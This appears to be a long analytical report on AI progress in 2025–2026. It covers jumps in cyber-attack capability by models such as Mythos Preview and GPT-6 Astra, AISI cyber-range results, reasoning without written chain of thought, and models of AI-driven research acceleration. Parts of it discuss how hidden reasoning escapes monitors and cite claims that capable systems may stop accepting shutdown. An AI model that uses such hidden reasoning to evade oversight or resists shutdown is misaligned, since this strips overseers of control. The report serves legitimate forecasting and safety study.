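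The record can look worse than it is because many people were wrong in the same direction. Most of these forecasters had to judge in 2025 whether the faster rate would last, and most gave that possibility too little weight. This is closer to one shared mistake than to many independent ones. Those who expected very fast progress did better, though not perfectly. Events have moved 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of a rapid takeoff, described. But it underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

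Some people predicted jumps or breaks in the trend, but most of these did not happen. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that a large increase in RL could bring the 50% horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the tasks METR then used, nearly two doublings short. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than before but had involved no very large jumps, even though developers had greatly scaled up RL and several had completed training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. He estimated that year's doubling time at about 135 days. He was right that there was no leap, but the change in rate he described, though it looked modest, was enough to make most forecasts for 2026 wrong.

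*METR Time Horizons* predicted the opposite, that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 once RL took up a large share of training compute. Ord had expected the easy gains to end for much the same reason. The November figure of 3.6 months per doubling shows no slowdown yet, and progress may even have sped up again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times.

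Even if the slowdown comes, it won't restore the lead time already lost. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, the horizon is about ten times as long as it would have been after two years of doubling every 7 months. When the old rate returns, growth continues from that higher point. A developer who had set an alarm by the old trend would be two years behind, just as if all the extra progress had come in a single jump.

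## Models that departed from the trend

Most forecasts for 2026 failed because the rate of progress had changed. Two models that year raised a different worry because each was well above the trend on some measure as soon as it appeared. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. People discuss these two models because they stood out, so they are good evidence of how large a departure can be, but not of how often departures happen.

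### Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index

Anthropic's system card (a developer's public account of a model's tests) for Mythos Preview introduced a method for detecting acceleration. The method starts from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. A statistical technique places models and benchmarks on one scale, so a model scores high by doing well on benchmarks that most other models fail. Two models' scores can therefore be compared even if the models were never tested on the same benchmarks.

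Anthropic then takes only those of its models that set a company record, plots their scores against time, and fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen model:

slope ratio = points per year after the break ÷ points per year before it

Anthropic placed the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The upward bend remained when Anthropic changed the data and the method, but its size varied widely. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, so the error bars on its score are wide.

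A single jump can produce a ratio of 4.3, so the ratio alone is not evidence of a lasting fourfold acceleration. Nine days after the announcement, Anthropic gave a plainer measure in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7. It fitted a line through its models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. That gap equals 5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years of progress, or about five months.

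The two measures are closely related. Suppose the earlier models lie exactly on a line that rises s points a year, and a new model arrives T years after the break, J points above the line. The score has then risen by sT + J points since the break, where the old trend would have given sT, so:

slope ratio = (sT + J) / sT = 1 + J / sT

With s = 13.6 and J = 5.8, the same jump gives very different ratios:

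| Break placed | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| 2 months earlier (Opus 4.6) | 3.6 |
| 4.5 months earlier (Opus 4.5) | 2.1 |
| 12 months earlier | 1.4 |

Anthropic's own figures for the first two breaks were 4.3 and 1.86, so most of its range comes from where the break is placed. The ratio will shrink over time if the jump was a one-off, and will stay high only if later models keep improving at the faster rate.

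Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, was about 1.0 point above the old trend line, which is within the margin of error. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, takes this to mean that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was a bigger model. At the end of May, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview either. This looks like a one-time jump rather than a steeper trend, but the Opus models are a weak test of that if size caused the jump. Mythos 5, the next model in the Mythos family, is a fairer comparison. It came out in June and was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks.

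Even a one-off jump of this size can use up most of a warning margin. Suppose a developer sets its alarm 6.8 points below the dangerous level, which is six months of progress at 13.6 points a year. If the next model arrives just as the trend reaches the alarm level and scores 5.8 points above the trend, only 1.0 point remains, or less than a month of progress at that rate.

Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research. The people involved told the company in interviews that the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic admits that this is the evidence it can least support publicly, because the details of the research are sensitive, though it gave outside reviewers more information. If the explanation is right, a curve fitted to Anthropic's older models would not have predicted the advance, just as curves fitted to Gopher-style models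 would not have predicted Chinchilla. Anthropic's researchers, unlike outsiders, could have predicted it from smaller experiments if the technique also worked at small scale.

Part of the jump may also come from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. In the public scores on Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* page, Anthropic's February model has 156 points and OpenAI's March model has 160. A company that trails can rise above its own trend by matching what competitors can already do, even if the world's best model improves little. Anthropic's scale differs from the public one, so the four-point gap can't be subtracted from the 5.8, but it suggests that the industry's best score rose less abruptly than Anthropic's.

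### Its cyber skills

Catching up explains less in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares models from all the leading developers. It combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and fits a line to the results since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same spring, was about three months ahead (1 to 5).

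Many people had thought the two models were about equal, partly because older benchmarks were saturated. On Cybench, an older set of hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview solved each of the 35 puzzles Anthropic used on all ten attempts. The gap became visible only when researchers released harder benchmarks.

The other reason was that testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview. An early checkpoint, a copy saved partway through development, was very close to GPT-5.5. The April version, which Anthropic gave to selected partners, was much stronger. By Epoch AI's figures, the gap between the two versions equals roughly four months of ordinary progress.

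AISI saw a similar difference in its cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must break into through a long sequence of steps. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the earlier checkpoint completed a range called "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6. That difference is weak evidence on its own, because two equally good models would show a gap at least this large in the same direction nearly one time in five. But the newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", a second range that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concludes that a later version of the same model can change an estimate of what AI can do. A developer that tests an early checkpoint and releases a later one may have used up part of its warning margin without noticing.

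Tests of the previous model, Opus 4.6, gave a faint warning. It had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded about 72% of the time in a formal test that Anthropic later built from such flaws. Anthropic had made enough attempts with Opus 4.6 to see that the ability existed. If "several hundred" means 300, six attempts would have had only a 4% chance of producing a success. But a success rate below 1% gave no indication that the ability would be reliable two months later.

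The Firefox result also makes the change look broader than it was. Anthropic ran 250 trials from 50 starting points, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws, so a model could raise its score across the whole test by learning to exploit those two. Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models when Anthropic removed the two flaws.

Anthropic has said that it did not train the model specifically for these skills, and that they came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. This fits Soares's prediction that ability will spread beyond what developers aim for. But these skills are close to ones Anthropic certainly did train for, because attacking software depends heavily on understanding code. Mythos Preview departed only slightly from the trend on ordinary software tasks. Including it shortens AISI's estimate of the doubling time for METR's 80% horizons from 4.2 months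 to 4.0. This may be partly because METR's tasks were too short to show a larger departure.

### The case for a smaller jump

An attacker needs to find a flaw and then exploit it. Epoch AI's index mostly measures skill at exploiting flaws, and the evidence of a jump in skill at finding them is much weaker.

Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Part of this rise may reflect how much was spent on searching. Anthropic had launched Project Glasswing, which offered partners up to $100 million in credits to search their own software with the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on using them. The security company AISLE reports that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier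 when someone has already picked out the code to examine.

The clearest test comes from curl, a widely used program whose maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems at a more advanced level than the earlier tools. Curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find. Still, if Mythos Preview had been far better at the search itself, the difference should have shown here.

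Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, and that its advantage in finding them was probably narrower, consisting of fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Heavier spending can't explain higher scores on a fixed benchmark.

The restricted release was itself a warning to everyone outside Anthropic. In July, AISI reported that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If that lag held, defenders would have had until the autumn before anyone could download a similar model, or longer if a model so far above the trend takes longer to match.

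### GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning

People or other programs can check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, so researchers want to know how much a model can work out without writing anything. The Think Fast project measured this as a time horizon, using problems the model had to answer immediately. GPT-5.5's 50% horizon was 3 minutes. The project's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

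In September the team tested GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought) puts the model's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. AISI estimated 30 minutes, based on mathematics alone. If these figures are right, the model passed the 2028 forecast more than a year early and may already have reached the level forecast for the end of the decade.

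The figure depends, however, on an assumption about how Astra would do on longer problems. Astra scored 98% or more on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and the set had few long problems on which it could fail. A curve fitted to the short-answer results alone gave a horizon of two and a half hours, with no upper limit on the error. The team then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems that would take people from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This brought the estimate down to 19 minutes. Adding three imaginary benchmarks instead of ten gave a median of 43 minutes. Leaving out the saturated benchmarks and adding none gave 9 minutes.

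One reader asked what justified the zeros, since the fitted curve had predicted something else. The team replied that a curve fitted to saturated tests isn't informative either, and that Astra still did badly on some much shorter problems, such as sudoku (31%). Assuming zeros is sensible, but it leaves the 15-to-40-minute range partly a matter of judgement. Even 9 minutes is above the 2028 forecast. The individual benchmarks that could still measure Astra had a median horizon of only 2 to 3 minutes, no better than GPT-5.5's overall figure, but that comparison understates Astra's ability because it leaves out the tests on which Astra did best.

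GPT-5.5's interval ran from under a minute to about an hour, so the two horizons alone can't establish how big the jump was. Scores on the same 37 benchmarks are better evidence. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of them and scored lower on four. Its average score across all 37 was 19.5 percentage points higher. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 1% and Astra 55%. On questions about cause and effect, GPT-5.5 scored 44% and Astra 100%. Astra's Sudoku score was only 6 points higher.

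A small part of this gain may come from elicitation, since the team gave Astra a different prompt from earlier models. In another experiment, adding a meaningless count from 1 to 500 after each question raised its score in competition mathematics by about 12 points. The comparison also omits GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released between the two models, so some of the gain may have appeared in Sol, where a test would have detected it.

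### What OpenAI measured before release

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports an even larger jump on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must explore unfamiliar game-like environments and work out how to succeed in them. Astra scored 99.9%, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored below 20%. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called the result a step change and wrote that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

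Someone who followed only OpenAI's models would have had little notice of this. But Anthropic's Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, so a tester who compared developers could have seen that the ability was developing. OpenAI also ran Astra with two changed settings, which it describes as closer to real use and not specific to the test. Nobody has published a score for Sol with the same changes, so elicitation could explain some of the difference between Sol and Astra.

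The cyber results include a clearer example of how test conditions affect the apparent size of a jump. OpenAI worried that models might have seen older software flaws in their training data, so it built a test from 20 serious browser flaws that came to light between June and August 2026. Astra succeeded 39.0% of the time and Sol, the older model, 5.5%, a sevenfold difference. But the test had stopped Sol after 300 turns, a limit that real customers would not face. With fewer limits, Sol reached 11.5%, so the jump was real but only a little more than threefold, about half the ratio first measured.

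Sol's 11.5% was also a usable warning, since it was well above zero. OpenAI had rated Sol "High" for cyber risk, one level below "Critical", the top of its scale. In August, before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that early tests could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it later confirmed that rating. The tests therefore identified the danger before the public had the model, though only by a matter of weeks.

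### AISI's ranges from April to December

In eight months, AISI's cyber ranges went from nearly unsolvable to solved several times. Each result below is the number of attempts in which the model completed the whole attack.

| Results published in 2026 | Range | Model | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| April–May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
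| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the newest range is much better protected and, unlike The Last Ones, has no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last a lot longer.

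This is the most abrupt result of all, from no successes to no failures between one model and its successor, partly because a range counts as solved only if every necessary step succeeds. In a 32-step attack, the length of The Last Ones, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time would finish about 3% of attempts. At 99% per step, it would finish 72%.

Results from the security company Irregular suggest that something like this happened. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Sol already succeeded in 94% of the company's separate network-attack challenges and 85% of those on finding and exploiting flaws, while Astra succeeded in all of them. Even small gains in reliability can decide whether a long attack succeeds. A tester who had combined Sol's scores on single skills in this way could have guessed that a model would soon complete a range like Zero Energy, but not which model.

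Irregular found almost no change in evasion (avoiding detection), on which Sol scored 51% and Astra 52%. Zero Energy did not test evasion because it had no security team watching. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that OpenAI's safeguards were off and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore strong evidence of a jump over Sol, but weaker evidence of how Astra would perform against real companies with security teams. Irregular reports that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

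Every completed run by the two Astra models succeeded, so the completion rate no longer distinguishes them, though time and cost still do. The median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra, which is about two months newer, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. These measures can keep a saturated test useful for a while, but they track efficiency and can't show which harder networks a model could break into.

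### Sorting the departures

Most of these cases have more than one cause:

| Case | Best description | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Anthropic's index | Level shift of about 5 months | A bigger model, and few benchmarks hard enough |
| Mythos Preview, exploiting flaws | Level shift of about 7 months | Saturated tests hid it at first |
| Flaws found through Project Glasswing | Mostly elicitation | Better judgement of severity also helped |
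| GPT-5.5, cyber index | Small level shift, or the start of a slope change | An interval of 1 to 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning | Saturated test, with a real jump of uncertain size | Assumed zero scores |
| GPT-6 Astra, recent browser flaws | Level shift | A turn limit doubled the apparent ratio |
| Zero Energy | Level shift and saturated test | All-or-nothing scoring |

The table has no clear slope change, because a single model can't establish one. But frequent level shifts add up to a slope change. If a shift worth five months of progress arrives every five months, about the time between Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, the average rate doubles. METR's estimate that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as before would fit this pattern and a smooth acceleration equally well. Either way, a developer that treats each jump as an exception and goes back to forecasting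 from the old trend line will keep expecting new capabilities later than they arrive.

None of the cases matches a gain in every field at once, and GPT-6 Astra, which comes closest, shows why. These are some of the scores that OpenAI published:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| SRE-Bench (analysing compiled software) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
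| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| MedChemBench (medicinal chemistry) | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 |

Scores in science computing, professional work and cybersecurity all rose sharply at once, a broader improvement than any in the experiments on reinforcement learning. Scores in biology and medicinal chemistry barely moved, though neither was near its ceiling. The last row is an overall index from an independent tester. A developer that used that index as its warning sign would have seen a rise of 0.3 points between two models whose success rates on recent browser flaws differed more than threefold.

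## AI systems that improve AI

Nearly all the trends so far come from a period when people did most of the research behind AI. In April 2026, Anthropic still credited human researchers with the advance behind Mythos Preview, but by autumn AI agents were doing much of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI's November 2026 *Technical primer* describes agents that write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

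More capable AI can do more research, and that research can produce more capable AI. AlphaGo Zero's self-play was a small loop of this kind. Once such a loop has a significant effect, the rate of progress depends on how capable AI already is, so earlier trends may be a poor guide. People disagree about how seriously to take this. When CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025, some observers saw a path to full automation and rapid acceleration, while others saw little more than a new kind of software tool.

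### The standard model

Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much a company can get out of a fixed amount of computing power. If a new method does the same job with half the compute, S doubles. Let E be all the research effort that has ever gone into the software. The standard model relates them like this:

S = E^r

The exponent r describes the returns to research. If r is 2, doubling the total effort quadruples S. If r is 0.5, doubling S takes four times the total effort, because researchers find the easy ideas first.

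Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so a doubling of S also doubles the research done each month. For S to double, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last. Since the research also runs twice as fast, each doubling takes this many times as long as the one before:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Successive doublings get faster if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so they take 6, 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months and so on. The infinite series adds up to 6 / (1 − 0.71), or about 20 months. With r = 1, every doubling takes six months. With r = 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last, so the second takes a year and the third two years.

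Here is the level of S in each case, starting from 1:

| Month | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 18 | 68 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

At month 3 the case that ends up slowest is slightly ahead. At month 9 only about a third of a doubling separates the fastest case from the slowest. METR's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon covered 3.6 doublings. A time horizon is not the same as S, but measurements that imprecise could not distinguish the three cases at month 9. By month 18 the cases are easy to tell apart, but the fast case then has less than three months left.

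In the fast case, the curve is smooth and each doubling takes only somewhat less time than the last, but a fixed warning margin still gives much less time than planned. A developer that expects six months per doubling and leaves a margin of three doublings is counting on 18 months. It gets 9.4 months if the alarm comes after the first doubling and 1.7 months if it comes after the sixth.

The formula reaches infinity at month 20, but no real system will. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) highlights a neglected quantity, the time it takes to go once around the loop. Growth can become infinite in a finite time only if that time shrinks rapidly toward zero. If each doubling takes at least a month, because a new model needs that long for training and testing, the fast case settles into one doubling a month from about month 18. That is ordinary exponential growth, but at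 4,096-fold a year, so the limit would do little to help anyone running tests.

### Estimates of r

In this model, S grows r times as fast as E, so r can be estimated by dividing the historical growth rate of S by that of E. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected evidence on software progress from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and measured effort by the number of human researchers in the field. Software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which would put r above 1 and imply that progress would keep accelerating once AI had fully automated the work.

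In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI surveyed ways of making such estimates and got values of r both above and below 1. The data on research effort are a particular weakness. For language models, they first counted published papers in natural language processing, which leaves out everything the field borrowed from the rest of AI. Suppose software efficiency triples in a year while the number of papers doubles. Then r is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6. If research effort actually quadrupled because other fields contributed so much, r is log 3 / log 4, or about 0.8, which implies a slowdown instead of an explosion.

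The most prominent recent use of the model is GovAI's paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, dated 28 September 2026. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They note that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, whereas copies of a capable enough AI could add the equivalent of millions. They think preliminary evidence suggests that the resulting loop could compress years of progress into months or less, despite diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

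According to Dong Jing's (董静) Chinese news report on the paper, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the paper cites central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9, based on historical data from three areas of AI research. If similar returns continue after full automation, AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

That forecast is very sensitive to r, even within the quoted range. If the first doubling takes six months, the simple model reaches a tenfold acceleration after 19 months with r = 1.9 and after about 50 months with r = 1.2, a difference that would matter to government planners. With r = 1, it never reaches a tenfold acceleration. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 covers only the central estimates, each of which has its own uncertainty. There is also no historical test of whether r would stay the same when AI systems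 replaced the people whose work supplied the data.

### Whether chips limit the loop

Testing ideas in AI research takes computing power. A company that suddenly had a million AI systems doing this research would have no more chips than before, and running those systems would leave fewer for experiments.

A common simplifying assumption, known as Cobb-Douglas, is that labour and experimental compute matter equally and that research output is the square root of their product. A hundred times the labour on the same chips then produces ten times the research. In the growth model, doubling S now speeds research up only by a factor of √2, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the one before. Growth therefore accelerates only if r is above 2, rather than above 1. The explosive case above becomes steady growth, and every value between 1.2 and 1.9 means a slowdown. This is probably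 too pessimistic, because companies keep buying chips and better software can reduce the compute each experiment needs. Still, an r slightly above 1 is not enough to show that growth would accelerate.

Much depends on how far labour can replace compute, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. The Cobb-Douglas function fixes this at 1. If it is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a lack of chips, but if it is below 1, the supply of chips eventually limits how much research can be done. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, even an unlimited number of researchers could at most double the research a company gets from a fixed stock of chips.

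In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In the basic version of their model, compute and labour could replace each other, but in a version that allowed for the growing scale of state-of-the-art models, they could not. The two versions differ on how large an experiment must be to be useful. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, clever people or AI systems can get by with fewer chips, but if ideas have to be tested at close to full size, each experiment needs more compute as models grow.

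One way to use less compute is to choose better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill on eight open-ended problems typical of frontier AI research. The model being tested chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, writes the code. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. A model that matches the expert's score with half the experimental compute gets a multiplier of 2.

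The best of 20 models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means that putting it in charge of problems like these is roughly like having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. Its runs cost about a thirtieth of the experts' average. The best models' multiplier took 14 months to double before December 2025 and has since doubled about every three months.

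Yet the models' final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months, with no such acceleration. Both results can be right if scores rise more and more slowly as an attempt uses more compute, because a small gain in score then corresponds to a large saving in chips. A plot of the scores alone would have shown no change in trend, even though progress measured by the multiplier became more than four times as fast. The multiplier is more relevant to the compute objection. But a 40-hour budget on one chip's worth of compute is tiny compared with a frontier training run, so TasteVal is evidence about saving compute in small experiments and doesn't resolve the disagreement between the two versions of Whitfill and Wu's model.

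Assuming a fixed stock of chips is a simplification. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models an economy in which progress in one research sector raises productivity in others, and higher output pays for more research. Together, these effects can offset diminishing returns to ideas. In AI, better models might design better chips and generate the revenue to buy them. This wider feedback loop would probably be slower than a software-only one, because factories and power stations take time to build. It would also give outsiders more to observe.

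### Measurements inside the companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some of the most detailed published figures on how much research its agents can do. OpenAI estimates that in October the agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The ratio of completed to uncompleted tasks nearly tripled in those seven months. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, reports that some researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents, and that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

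The September paper relays the more impressive-sounding statement that OpenAI's systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days to finish. Both statements can be true, since a system can often complete a long task and still fail more than half of the shorter ones. But they give very different impressions of how close the research is to full automation.

Anthropic reported a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that AI systems complete with only high-level supervision. The paper puts this at 26% in August 2026, compared with 1% five months earlier. A share like this has a peculiar relation to speed. Suppose that AI does its share instantly and people do the rest at their old pace:

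| Share of the work AI does | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times |
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

On this arithmetic, the increase from 1% to 26% matters much less than the last few percentage points would. Research could therefore speed up sharply as automation nears completion, even if the share rose steadily and r was low. However, the table understates the present effect because AI also helps people with work they still supervise closely.

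Output is a rough measure of how much AI helps AI researchers. Anthropic says its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to this figure and found in each that coding agents alone had more than doubled how much a researcher gets done. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is a strong assumption for AI-written code, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

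METR's staff then spent eleven weeks examining the company directly and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before. The most concrete public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did earlier, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

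METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This counts somewhat against the strictest form of the compute objection, but outsiders can't check how much because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks.

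### From faster research to r

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall capability depends on software and training compute. If the two used to contribute equally to progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3. Under the Cobb-Douglas assumption, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times, because the chips for experiments don't increase with it. She then raises the estimate to about tenfold because ideas have become harder to find after months of faster progress. Anthropic's employees informally estimate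 their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

Those two numbers agree, which is encouraging, but neither is an estimate of r. Self-reports about productivity are unreliable, and Cotra's figure depends on assumptions about the things in dispute. Even a perfectly measured tenfold speed-up would only show how much effort AI adds, while r is about how much progress that effort produces as ideas run out. The same is true of OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26%. TasteVal's multiplier comes a little closer because it measures what a better researcher gets from a given amount of compute, but its problems are fixed, so it can't show whether the next generation of problems will be harder.

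The acceleration itself also doesn't prove that r is above 1. If AI increased research effort tenfold once, and effort then went back to growing at its old rate, progress would speed up at first whether r was 2 or 0.5. The pace would then fall back as the accumulated total caught up with the new level of effort. While companies are still handing over more of the work to AI each month, effort keeps rising for that reason alone, so we would expect a year of faster progress under either value.

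To estimate r, researchers would have to track effort and software progress together for long enough to see how much extra effort it takes to maintain a given pace. They would have to count AI labour as well as staff, and separate gains in software from gains due to more chips. The September paper recommends that governments require companies to report the extent of automation, the pace of progress and how they allocate research spending, which would provide some of the necessary data. At present, even the pace is hard to judge from outside. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can still argue that capability jumped once, at Mythos Preview, with no change in the rate of progress afterwards. Scores from the company's unreleased models make that hard to argue, and they helped raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

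Anthropic has nonetheless tied one of its thresholds to the pace of AI progress. Its policy refers to "dramatically accelerated progress", which Cotra explains as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause of the speedup. The company has said it may be about to meet this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

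Watching for a doubled pace is sensible because it doesn't require knowing r, but the doubling comes late if r is high. In the worked case with r = 2, the pace has doubled by month 10, halfway to the point where the formula breaks down. An investigation as long as METR's would take about a quarter of the remaining time.

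## Whether good behaviour in tests carries over

Fast progress would worry developers less if good behaviour in one model reliably predicted good behaviour in the next. Soares expects that it won't, because he thinks a system that reasons better will abandon habits that get in the way of its objectives, such as accepting shutdown. Researchers can't test this on systems that don't exist yet, but they can test how far trained behaviour carries over to new settings. They have found several cases where models kept their skills in a new setting but stopped behaving well.

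### Skill without the goal

The first clear demonstrations came from agents that play simple video games. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which it has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the team moved the coin to random places, the agent still dealt with the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, apparently because it had learned to go right.

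Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent earns little reward in a new setting because it competently pursues something else. To separate this from plain incompetence, they compare two explanations of the agent's path, τ. One treats it as an agent pursuing some reward R, and the other as a device following some rule d with no goal:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

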